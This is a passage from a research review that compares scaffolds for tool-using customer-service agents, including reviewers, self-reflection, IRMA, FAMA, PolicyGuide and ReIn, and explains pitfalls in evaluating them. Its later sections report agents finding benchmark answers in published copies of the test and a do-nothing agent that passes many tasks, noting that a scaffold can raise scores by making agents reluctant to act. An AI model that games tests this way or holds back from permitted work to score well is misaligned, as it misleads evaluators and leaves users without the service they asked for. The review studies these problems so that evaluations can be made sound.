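| Self-reflection (retriever and verifier) | 51.1% | 18.3% | 44.8% | 20.0% |

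The review's measured effect depends on the baseline. Compared with function calling, the reviewed agent scored 9.4 points lower on retail and 2.4 points higher on airline. Compared with ReAct, it scored the same on retail and 5.2 points higher on airline. Against both baselines, it did relatively better on the airline tasks. These depend more on written rules, so a verifier that looks only for broken rules should be most useful there.

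The airline advantage over function calling is fragile, though. Mishra and colleagues found that in some airline tasks the reference answer was wrong or the simulated customer had strayed from its instructions. Without those tasks, function calling scored 60.0% and self-reflection 55.6%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the percentages are consistent with 31 remaining tasks for function calling and 36 for self-reflection. The reviewed agent's successful conversations were also longer than function calling's, by about five turns on retail and seven on airline.

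Saeidi and colleagues later tested a different kind of self-reflection on open Qwen models. The agent analyzes and revises its intermediate outputs before giving its final response, without a separate retriever and verifier.

| Model and domain | ReAct, pass^1 | Self-reflection, pass^1 | ReAct, pass^5 | Self-reflection, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, retail | 17.2% | 31.3% | 8.7% | 10.4% |
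| Qwen3-14B, retail | 25.2% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, retail | 43.5% | 42.9% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 32.0% | 33.2% | 26.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 18.4% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 30.4% | 25.2% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, airline | 24.4% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |

Self-reflection raised the average success rate in five of the eight comparisons but pass^5 in only three. The two smallest models gained most on retail, where ReAct had lowered their scores. For the 14B model, self-reflection only brought the score back to about the 32.6% it had reached with function calling. The 32B model got worse in both domains.

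On the airline tasks, the 4B model's average rose by a point, but its pass^5, the share of tasks it solved in all five runs, fell from 26% to 14%. Each review gives the model another chance to change a correct decision. If an agent always solves a certain task and a reviewer then spoils 5% of its runs, the average falls only to 95%, but the chance of five successes in a row falls to 0.95⁵, or 77%.

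### When corrections outweigh the damage

Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often it corrects errors, how often it spoils correct answers and how many errors the agent makes without it. Ta and colleagues measured the first two on BFCL's single-turn tests. In their abstract, helpfulness is the percentage of the agent's errors that feedback corrects, and harmfulness is the percentage of its correct responses that feedback makes worse. Call these h and d, and let e be the agent's error rate without review. For N tasks:

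- The agent gets eN tasks wrong, and review corrects h·eN of them.
- The agent gets (1 − e)N tasks right, and review spoils d·(1 − e)N of them.
- The net change in accuracy is therefore e·h − (1 − e)·d.

Review improves accuracy when e·h is greater than (1 − e)·d, which rearranges to e > d / (h + d).

The best reviewer, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, had a helpfulness of 36.8% and a harmfulness of 11.7%. Ta and colleagues describe this as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. But this reviewer improves accuracy overall only if the agent is wrong more than 0.117 / (0.368 + 0.117), or about 24%, of the time. If the agent is right nine times in ten, the reviewer spoils more answers than it corrects, because it sees nine right answers for each wrong one.

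GPT-4o was already well below that error rate. Without review, it scored 90.9% on requests that needed a tool and 84.9% on recognizing when no tool was suitable. The formula predicts that o3-mini's reviews would lower these scores by 7.3 and 4.4 points. Ta and colleagues instead report that the scores rose to 91.8% and 91.0%.

They also define the measures as percentages of all test cases. Helpfulness would then be the share of all cases in which the agent was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. This can't be right either, since the reviewer can't correct the agent in 36.8% of all cases if the agent is wrong in only 9% to 15% of them.

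A different starting accuracy in this experiment wouldn't solve the problem. Under the first definition, review makes 11.7% of the correct answers wrong and corrects only 36.8% of the wrong ones, so accuracy afterwards can't exceed 88.3%. Under the second, 11.7% of all cases end up wrong because of the reviewer, which gives the same limit. Both reported scores are above that limit. The two results for GPT-4o as reviewer also exceed their own limits.

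The percentages may instead refer only to cases where the reviewer intervened. If 36.8% of interventions corrected an error and 11.7% caused one, the reviewer would have to intervene in about 4% of the tool requests and 24% of the cases with no suitable tool to produce the reported gains. Both figures are possible, but Ta and colleagues don't define the measures this way. The separate 24% threshold follows from the definition in their abstract, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate of when their reviewer helps.

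Their accuracy figures also conflict. The table with helpfulness and harmfulness lists a no-suitable-tool score of 90.4% when GPT-4o reviews calls using the detailed BFCL prompt. The full results list 84.6% for what appears to be the same set-up, slightly below the score without review.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and tests it with a different kind of intervention. During a task, a small critic model predicts whether the agent will fail. If failure seems likely, the scaffold either undoes the last action and lets the agent try again, or keeps the action and adds a warning. The critic scored 0.94 at telling failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

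The interventions weren't useful, even though the predictions were accurate. On HotPotQA questions, interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7's fell by at most four percentage points. The gap arose mainly because the two agents reacted differently to being interrupted.

In a pilot on ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention corrected about 12% of its failures and turned about 56% of its successes into failures, which put the threshold at 82%. The failure rate was above that threshold, so the formula predicted a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. Applying the pilot's rates to the full set's lower starting success rate would have predicted a gain of about 8 points. A pilot may therefore predict whether intervention helps more reliably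 than how much it helps.

Estimates of h and d also need a control for ordinary variation between runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task and is run twice without a reviewer, the second run will appear to correct about half of the first run's failures and spoil about half of its successes. Running the unreviewed agent twice would show how much of h and d comes from this variation.

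### False alarms

A mistaken objection does damage only if the agent acts on it. According to *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a more capable model is better at choosing which answers to reject, but not at repairing them. When a model reviewed its own work, it rejected 35% of its correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. Every time the answering model followed one of these mistaken objections, its new answer was wrong, and the others were harmless only because it ignored them.

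Harmfulness is thus roughly the rate of false alarms multiplied by how often the agent gives in to them. Training an agent to accept feedback can raise both h and d. *CAST* (2026) trains both tool-calling agents and their critics. The trained agents resist feedback about half as much as untrained ones, which helps if the critic is usually right. The critics flagged 33.2% of the agents' actions per task. *CAST* presents this as a sign that the critics aren't too pessimistic, but whether they are depends on how many of the actions were faulty.

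On BFCL, Apple's reviewer often flagged correct tool calls as incomplete because there were no results yet, although it was meant to review calls before they ran. These false alarms caused unnecessary rounds of review in 23% of cases. An explicit instruction that a tool call is complete by itself reduced the figure to 8%.

Ta and colleagues then had a model rewrite the reviewer's prompt based on the reviewer's mistakes, which made the prompt more than four times as long. With GPT-5 mini as reviewer, the new prompt raised the score on tool requests from 91.0% to 92.5%, and on cases with no suitable tool from 87.6% to 90.4%. The improvement didn't carry over to tool requests in BFCL's community-contributed tasks, where the agent scored 78.5% with this prompt and 79.2% without any review.

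Ordinary code can do some of the reviewing. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes code that checks shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, before an agent runs them. The code caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones. Checking only the syntax and whether the program exists caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from checking options against help texts, which are often incomplete.

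Even a 10% false-alarm rate is a problem when errors are rare. If 5 of every 100 commands are invalid, the full check rejects about 5 bad commands and 9 or 10 good ones. An airline could avoid these false alarms for its basic economy rule by using code, which can check the fare type in the booking exactly.

### Choosing which calls to review

Review also takes time. Apple's feedback loop lengthened the average τ²-bench conversation from 159 to 384 seconds, and a single BFCL request from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds. An airline might prefer to review only the calls where it is most likely to help.

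It can't identify those calls by comparing conversations with many reviews to conversations with few, because harder tasks tend to involve more calls and so more reviews. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Each time the agent proposed a call, the scaffold randomly chose whether to review it or run it directly. Comparing the final outcomes then gives an estimate of how much one review of a certain kind of call contributes when later reviews are still chosen at random.

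GPT-6 Luna reviewed calls by two agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and could approve a call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. On τ-bench's retail tasks, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls helped both when they changed the database and when they only read from it. Among the changes, the evidence of a benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items but not for changing payments. Among the reads, review helped with identifying the customer and looking up order details. A lookup can't damage an order by itself, but an agent that looks up the wrong order may then cancel it.

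For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing reads had almost no effect on average, although reviewing requests for account details helped. Sawarni and colleagues also tested nine simple policies for GPT-5 nano, each of which reviewed every call of one type and no others. With 456 conversations per policy, all nine had a positive estimated gain over no review.

The results on ToolSandbox's phone tasks are less certain. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls raised the score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing the tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. But there were 49 groups of calls, and two or three would be expected to show a significant result by chance even if review had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a new experiment.

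The reviewer was also a newer model than GPT-5 nano and could replace a call, so some of the benefit may come from a better model taking over certain steps. Running whole conversations with GPT-6 Luna alone would show whether a separate reviewer is worth having.

### Asking the agent to check its own work

The simplest form of review is a sentence in the agent's prompt. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested this on FoamBench, a set of 110 engineering problems in which an agent sets up and runs fluid simulations. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, solved 106 of them, or 96.4%. It again solved 106 when Shi and Zhang told it to reflect on its files and script before starting the simulation.

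They conclude that a modern model already does this kind of checking without being told. The experiment is a weak test of that explanation because the added instruction largely repeated the original prompt, which already told the agent to compare its set-up with a worked example and check that its files were consistent before any run.

There was also little left to improve, since a perfect reviewer could have corrected only four failures and added 3.6 points. By the break-even formula, a reviewer that corrected half of the failures would have helped only if it spoiled fewer than 2 of the 106 successes. Shi and Zhang ran each version once, so they couldn't have detected an effect that small.

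Other kinds of help made a large difference on the same problems. Requiring the agent to read a relevant tutorial raised its success rate from 80.9% to 96.4%. Letting it run up to ten simulation commands, and read the log after each, also raised the rate, which was 71.8% with a limit of two. A failed simulation takes some computing time, and the agent can see from the log what to fix. An airline's agent can't experiment like this, so it has more reason to check a call before running it.

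## Supplying the relevant rules and tools at each turn

A reviewer corrects a call after the agent has proposed it, but a scaffold can also improve what the agent reads before it decides. The operator's policy is usually at the top of the prompt, so by the time the Boston passenger agrees to the 4:40 flight, several messages and tool results have come after the rule about basic economy. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests an extreme version of this problem. Each task has its own policy of 20 to 124 pages, and details from it still apply dozens of tool calls after the agent has read them.

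### Errors in τ-bench conversations

Mishra and colleagues ran GPT-4o on every τ-bench task up to five times, read the conversations and sorted the errors by cause:

- The agent forgets part of a request, such as one of several items, or changes the wrong item.
- The agent breaks one of the operator's rules.
- The agent misreads the customer's intent, for example by processing a return when the customer wants an exchange.
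- The simulated customer departs from its instructions.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order. The agent returns the bottle first, which changes the order's status. The exchange then fails because the shop exchanges items only from orders marked "delivered", a rule that was in the agent's prompt from the start.

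Prompt engineers then rewrote customers' requests by hand, adding the relevant rules and tools, and the agent completed most of the tasks.

### IRMA and follow-up questions

Mishra and colleagues automated this rewriting in a scaffold called IRMA, short for Input-Reformulation Multi-Agent. It adds three things to the agent's input:

1. Ordinary code stores the customer's messages and repeats them, so that the original request stays in view.
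2. A helper model writes a checklist of the policy rules that apply. It returns "None" if the customer is only answering the agent's question.
3. Another helper lists the few most relevant tools, with a one-line explanation of each.

IRMA also uses a prompt called FACT (Follow-up Question Acting), which instructs the agent to ask for missing information before it calls a tool. Under ReAct, the agent often calls a tool too early, gets an error and only then asks. FACT also instructs the agent to ask about conflicting information, such as when a customer requests a refund for three passengers but the booking lists two.

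For the Boston passenger, the stored messages would repeat the $80 limit, and the checklist should include the fare rule. Neither would mention an aisle seat, because IRMA stores only the current conversation, not preferences from earlier ones.

The table compares IRMA with function calling, using GPT-4o as the agent.

| Scaffold | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^5 | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 |
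|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 60.5% | 26.1% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| IRMA | 58.3% | 37.4% | 45.2% | 30.0% |

Plain function calling still had a higher average success rate than IRMA on retail. On airline, IRMA led by about three percentage points if its score was 45.2%, as in the paper's detailed tables, or about five if it was 47.2%, as in the main table.

IRMA's clearer benefit is consistency. In all five runs, it solved 43 of the 115 retail tasks, compared with 30 for function calling, and 15 of the 50 airline tasks, compared with 10. Because the averages are nearly equal, IRMA must also fail some tasks more consistently, which makes those failures easier to find in testing.

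The abstract reports a 12.7-point pass^5 lead over function calling, but that figure leaves out tasks with wrong reference answers or faulty customer instructions. The lead on all tasks is 10.7 points.

Mishra and colleagues also tested the modules separately on the airline tasks.

| Version of IRMA | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored messages only | 41.6% | 16% |
| Rule checklist only | 41.6% | 14% |
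| Tool list only | 42.4% | 10% |
| Messages and checklist | 42.8% | 22% |
| Messages and tool list | 44.8% | 12% |
| Checklist and tool list | 38.0% | 16% |
| All three | 45.2% | 30% |
| All three, with ReAct's prompt instead of FACT | 40.0% | 22% |

No module on its own reached the 20% pass^5 of function calling. Stored messages and the checklist were the best pair, which fits the finding that agents forget requests and rules. But each task accounts for two points of pass^5, so the ranking of the weaker versions could easily change in another experiment.

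The follow-up questions seem to matter as much as the reminders, because the agent often can't get the information a checklist calls for without asking the customer. With ReAct's prompt, the full set of modules raised pass^5 only from 18% to 22%, a gain of two tasks. Adding FACT alone to GPT-4o's function calling lowered performance by 12%.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) records facts from the conversation and tool results, such as a ticket's fare type, in a separate ledger. The scaffold adds the ledger to the prompt and uses it to check proposed changes against the policy. This raised average pass^k across four customer-service domains, again with the largest gains on the stricter measures of consistency.

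### FAMA: choosing helpers from a model's failures

IRMA uses the same helpers for every model, although models fail in different ways and a small model may struggle with the extra text. FAMA, which Saeidi and colleagues developed, chooses the helpers after looking at the failures:

1. The agent attempts the tasks without helpers.
2. For each failed task, separate analysts look for broken rules, facts misread from tool results, misunderstandings and unfinished work.
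3. An orchestrator reads the analysts' reports and the whole conversation and identifies the main cause. It can disregard a mistake that the agent later corrected.
4. Another model chooses a small set of helpers to address that cause.
5. The agent runs again with only the recommended helpers.

The available helpers include IRMA's three, plus a planner, a verifier and one that rewrites complicated tool results. On τ-bench, the final set-up included stored messages in all eight combinations of the four Qwen models and two domains, and the rule checklist in seven of them. The table compares FAMA with IRMA and with whichever of function calling and ReAct scored higher.

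| Model and domain | Better simple scaffold, pass^1 | IRMA, pass^1 | FAMA, pass^1 | Better simple scaffold, pass^5 | IRMA, pass^5 | FAMA, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 32.0% | 30.0% | 37.6% | 26.0% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 18.4% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 8.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 30.4% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, airline | 24.4% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
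| Qwen3-4B, retail | 24.9% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 32.6% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 13.0% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38.0% | 26.9% | 40.5% | 11.0% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, retail | 43.5% | 38.8% | 44.2% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% |

IRMA had a higher average success rate than the better simple scaffold in only three of the eight comparisons, so its results with GPT-4o don't carry over well to these models. FAMA had a higher rate in seven and lost to ReAct in the other, with the 32B model on the airline tasks. With the 14B model on those tasks, FAMA was slightly less consistent than IRMA.

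The helpers ran on the 72B model even when the agent was much smaller. Some of the 4B model's gain may therefore come from a stronger model reading the policy for it. When the agent was also the 72B model, FAMA raised the average by 4.8 points on airline and 0.7 on retail.

Another problem is that Saeidi and colleagues appear to have diagnosed failures on the same tasks they later scored. The published algorithm takes one set of tasks, and the paper describes no separate test set. They also report the best number of stored messages for each model and domain. Choosing the best of several settings on the test tasks favors settings that scored well by chance.

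This effect can be estimated from the published results. The difference between pass^1 and pass^2 shows how much runs of the same task vary, which implies an error of about two points in most of these averages. If four settings were equally good, the best score among them would be about two points too high on average. That could explain the small retail gains of the 32B and 72B models, but not the 14B model's 18-point gain on airline. Diagnosing failures on half of the tasks and scoring on the other half would avoid the problem.

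FAMA's results on ACEBench come from only 30 tasks. The largest gain, from 23.3% to 50.0% with the 72B model, is eight more tasks solved. Adding FAMA to the benchmark's basic agent did not change the 32B model's success rate. With the 14B model, FAMA on top of ReAct solved one more task than ReAct alone but followed the reference steps less closely.

Here FAMA selected a planner, usually with a verifier, so these gains aren't evidence that supplying rules helps. In one task, the basic agent repeatedly fails to send a message to Frank because it has entered "user" as the sender's name. With a planner and verifier, the agent asks for both names, learns that the sender is Grace and sends the message.

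On the 20 telehealth tasks of τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench with more varied customers, function calling or ReAct had a slightly higher average than FAMA for three of the four models.

FAMA takes less time than using every helper. With the 32B model, the average airline task took 60 seconds under ReAct, 91 under FAMA and 150 under IRMA.

### Following a procedure from start to finish

A checklist reminds the agent of the rules, but the agent must still work out which step comes next. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, moved some of this work into code. Their scaffold, Thinker, represents each business procedure as a state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. It can hide every tool except those for verifying identity until the customer has proved who they are. The first request to change an order only checks the details and returns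 a message asking for confirmation. The code makes the change after the customer agrees.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, Thinker raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.3% to 82.6% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 49.6% to 81.9%. Both baselines used the same corrected tasks and improved customer simulator as Thinker. The state machines account for only part of the gains, because Thinker also removes old tool results from the prompt and adds a product-search tool that turns a request such as "most expensive, size 9" into a database filter.

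Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, apply a similar idea without rebuilding the agent. They contrast it with their earlier *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks any call that would change the database against a checklist before it runs. This check can't catch a skipped step that involves no such call. In the telecom tasks, for example, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change and check the result, all on the customer's phone. They found that 27 of the 50 telecom rules require steps in a particular order, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the shop.

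PolicyGuide first uses GPT-5.4 to turn the policy into a graph of steps and decisions. The researchers checked each graph against the policy but didn't edit it. During a conversation, the scaffold does the following after each customer message:

1. A verifier model identifies the customer's open requests and loads the saved position of each one in the graph.
2. It moves forward through the graph until it reaches a requirement that the conversation hasn't met. Facts count only if a tool has confirmed them, while choices and consent count if the customer has stated them.
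3. The scaffold saves the new positions and gives the agent an instruction for the next step.

If the agent proposes a change too early, the scaffold removes the call and runs the verifier again. It does this only once per customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call can get past it.

For the Boston passenger, the verifier would accept "standard economy" only after `get_booking` had returned it, but it would accept the customer's word for the choice of the 4:40 flight. Like the retriever-and-verifier review, it would let the agent book 22B.

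The table gives success rates on τ²-bench with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier.

| Scaffold | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^4 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^4 | Telecom, pass^1 | Telecom, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 64.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% | 59.6% | 38.4% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 71.0% | 58.0% | 80.0% | 60.5% | 40.6% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 77.5% | 62.0% | 80.9% | 61.4% | 86.6% | 61.4% |

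PolicyGuide helped most in telecom, where the order of steps matters most. Its pass^4 score was 42 points higher than ReAct's in telecom and 16 points higher in airline (95% interval 2 to 30). The difference in retail was not significant.

However, the telecom baseline is surprisingly low, given that other models released within weeks of GPT-5.4 score above 99% on the leaderboard. The agent may have run with little built-in reasoning, so the gain may not carry over to stronger set-ups.

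On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard correctly handled all 24 that call for a refusal in every run, while PolicyGuide did so for 22. Of the 26 tasks that require a change, PolicyGuide solved 9 in every run, while PolicyGuard solved only 5, the same number as ReAct, so blocking wrong changes had not made the agent more reliable at completing the right ones.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs both the graph and a separate verifier. They report pass^4 on all 50 airline tasks and on 40 tasks from each of the other domains.

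| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the original policy, no graph | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Giving the agent the graph without a verifier reduced its retail score by more than 20 points, so a better description of the procedure isn't enough if the agent has to keep track of its own place in it. The full system's 15-point retail gain is less reliable, since it shrinks to under 2 points across all 114 tasks.

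The verifier costs $0.34 to $0.56 per task, and conversations with it take 5.5 to 5.8 times as long as under ReAct, averaging over three minutes.

If a scaffold omits a rule when it converts the policy, a test of rule-following based on the converted rules will also miss violations of that rule. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, avoids this by measuring violations against separate, hand-written sets of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules. For PolicyGuide, two of the researchers wrote an independent list of required telecom steps. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right result and completed every step in order in 56% of runs, compared with 18% under ReAct and 13% with PolicyGuard.

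### Recovering from a user's unclear or impossible request

A customer can cause an error that no policy anticipates. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied ambiguous requests, such as "upgrade it" when "it" could mean several things, and requests for services that the agent's tools don't support. They wrote six openings for each of 98 τ-bench tasks, making 588 test conversations. Each opening consists of a flawed request, a mistaken reply from the agent and a follow-up from the customer, such as "That's not what I meant."

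Reasoning Inception (ReIn) leaves the agent's system prompt and weights unchanged. A separate model reads the conversation and the list of tools. If it detects an error, it writes a short diagnosis and recovery plan, which the scaffold inserts as though the agent had written it with the `think` tool. The plan is to file an internal report and then complete the task if the request is ambiguous, or to transfer the customer to a person if the request is unsupported.

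Without ReIn, the agents succeeded in almost none of the ambiguous cases and about 20% of the unsupported ones. ReIn raised the combined success rate with every detector model. In three repeat runs on one type of ambiguous airline request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ReIn solved 5, 7 and 7 of the 27 tasks.

The near-zero baseline results mostly from the scoring. To pass in ambiguous cases, the agent had to file a report with a tool that Kim and colleagues had added, and the original system prompt gave no instruction to do so. An agent that asked what the customer meant and then made the right booking would still have failed. Scoring the booking separately would show whether ReIn helps customers or mainly gets the agent to file reports.

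Inserted advice also has limited influence. In another test, the recovery plan told the agent to begin its reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience" instead of calling a tool, and the success rate was 0%. The agent receives ReIn's advice as tool output, and Kim and colleagues attribute the result to training that gives system prompts priority over tool outputs. A scaffold that inserted a customer's seat preference in the same way could have similar trouble.

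One unsupported request adds an aisle seat to Mia Li's booking from New York to Seattle. She says she really needs it, but the benchmark has no tool for choosing seats. The agent succeeds only if it transfers her to a person, and fails if it books the flight and tells her it can't select the seat. The transfer is probably right for a customer with a bad knee, but someone who only mildly prefers the aisle might rather have the ticket.

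## Telling a scaffold's effect from other causes

ReIn may have raised scores mainly by telling the agent to file the reports that the benchmark required. Other scaffold comparisons have less obvious problems. A scaffold can appear to work because it used more computation, its prompt contained some of the answers, the benchmark's answer key was wrong, or it had a lucky run.

### Changing one component at a time

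To find out whether a reviewer improves its agent, the airline should run the agent with and without the reviewer, keeping the model, reasoning setting, policy, tools, tasks and simulated customer the same. The version without the reviewer should also get about as much computation, for example by drafting several calls and choosing among them.

Changing only one component of a scaffold is difficult. The function-calling and ReAct scaffolds in τ-bench differ in reasoning, call format and error handling. Zhang and colleagues also found that the function-calling scaffold keeps only the first call when a model makes several at once. Comparing the two scaffolds therefore tests at least four changes together.

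The model can also change without the researcher noticing. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks and recorded what went wrong. Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter could send one call to a copy of a model with 4-bit weights and the next to an 8-bit copy. Some agents stopped without an error message when they reached a provider's rate limit, and the benchmark counted this as a wrong answer. A scaffold with several helper models makes more calls, so it may reach the limit more often. Running both versions of an agent during the same hours and recording rate-limit failures separately would reduce these problems.

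Reading the logs of past runs can't replace an experiment. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed when they took explicit steps to check their results. But an agent can check a result only after producing one, so attempts that went wrong early probably contain fewer checks. The Sawarni study avoids this problem by assigning reviews at random.

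### Comparing models, scaffolds and whole systems

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the first model did better in that scaffold. If each ran in an agent built specially for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the higher score may come from a better scaffold rather than a better model.

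A company choosing a finished product needs a comparison of complete systems, while a company replacing the model in its own scaffold needs the first kind of comparison. Zhu and colleagues ask researchers to state which parts of the system they are testing. Everything else should stay the same or vary according to a plan announced beforehand.

A scaffold experiment keeps the model fixed and varies the code around it, so the result applies to that model. For example, Fan and colleagues' planning component raised the success rate of only the weakest of four models.

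These comparisons are easy to mix up. To show how much scaffolds matter, Kapoor and colleagues cite two web agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points but whose costs differed ninefold. The SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577. Because the models also differed, the example shows that one complete system was better value, but not how much of the saving came from the scaffold.

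### Matching the computing cost

The argument for judging agents by cost as well as accuracy goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by Kapoor, Stroebl and others. It argued that many leading agents were needlessly complex and expensive. It also plotted accuracy against cost to find the agents worth considering, which are those on the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

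In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) applied this approach to ReAct and four extensions of it, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests were HotPotQA, FEVER (deciding whether evidence supports a claim) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives average accuracy over three runs with different random seeds, with tokens used per task in parentheses.

| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
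|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3% (9,200) | 62.2% (3,500) | 75.7% (3,700) |
| ReAct, then one review of the answer | 39.2% (12,400) | 63.7% (6,000) | 85.9% (4,800) |
| Most common answer from three attempts | 44.4% (27,800) | 63.3% (10,800) | 79.2% (11,400) |
| Model combines three attempts | 42.8% (35,400) | 66.7% (15,000) | 87.7% (13,900) |
| Reflexion, up to seven attempts | 46.0% (46,600) | 78.4% (18,700) | 84.7% (5,700) |

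On HotPotQA, Reflexion beat plain ReAct by 7.7 points but used five times as many tokens. Its lead over a vote among three attempts was only 1.6 points, and it used 67% more tokens than the vote. The vote's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the three runs, so a lead this small could be chance.

Reflexion also had a success signal, since the code stopped each task as soon as the answer matched the key. Simhadri acknowledges that this makes both its accuracy and its cost look better than they would be in deployment. The signal matters most on FEVER, which has only three possible answers. An agent with seven attempts and the same stopping rule would score 100% just by trying a different answer each time. Reflexion's 16-point gain on FEVER is therefore poor evidence that its critiques help.

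The mathematics results are more favorable to reviewing. A single review without the answer key raised accuracy by 10 points, using about 1,000 extra tokens. It beat Reflexion, and it beat the three-attempt vote with less than half the tokens. But ReAct's starting score of 75.7% is well below GPT-4's in the 2023 self-correction tests. The review may have fixed answers that ReAct left unfinished or badly formatted, rather than correcting mathematical errors.

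Researchers can match computation by tokens, money or time, and the choice affects the result. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy against tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy against dollars in only one. Prices also change, and OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. Reporting both token counts and prices lets readers redo the comparison later.

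More computation doesn't always improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Giving the control as much computation as the scaffold uses can therefore make the scaffold look either better or worse.

### Test answers in the prompt

Kapoor and colleagues found that the example conversations in τ-bench's few-shot scaffold included tasks from the airline test. Their October 2025 paper appears to be the first published report of this leak. On December 8, 2025, they removed the scaffold's results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard.

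An agent that has seen a worked solution to a test task can copy it. Its score could then rise even if the examples gave no help with new requests, and the rise could be mistaken for evidence that examples improve customer service. The leaked file that Kapoor and colleagues identified covers only airline tasks, so it doesn't explain the retail results from Zhang and colleagues' test of four scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues still advise caution about their few-shot scores.

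Kapoor and colleagues discovered the problem only after paying for the full evaluation, when they used a language model to search the agents' logs for suspicious behavior. They could not see it in the scores. A simpler precaution is to compare every example in a scaffold's prompt with the test tasks before running the evaluation.

Tools can also leak answers. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the same log analysis found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. If only one of two scaffolds can search the web, such leaks will look like a benefit of that scaffold's design. Using the test tasks to choose a scaffold's settings, as FAMA's developers appear to have done, is a milder form of the same problem.

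### Faulty tasks and simulated customers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a set of guidelines called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, tested an agent that ends every conversation without doing anything as part of an audit of τ-bench. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In every task it passed, the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged. Zhang and colleagues counted slightly fewer such retail tasks, 5 of 115.

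The idle agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^5 on the airline tasks is also 38%. GPT-4o's pass^5 was 20% with function calling and 30% with IRMA. None of the Qwen agents in the FAMA tests reached 38% on the airline tasks, even in average score. A scaffold could raise these scores just by making an agent more reluctant to act. Studies should therefore include the idle agent as a baseline and report separately on tasks that require a change, as the PolicyGuide study did.

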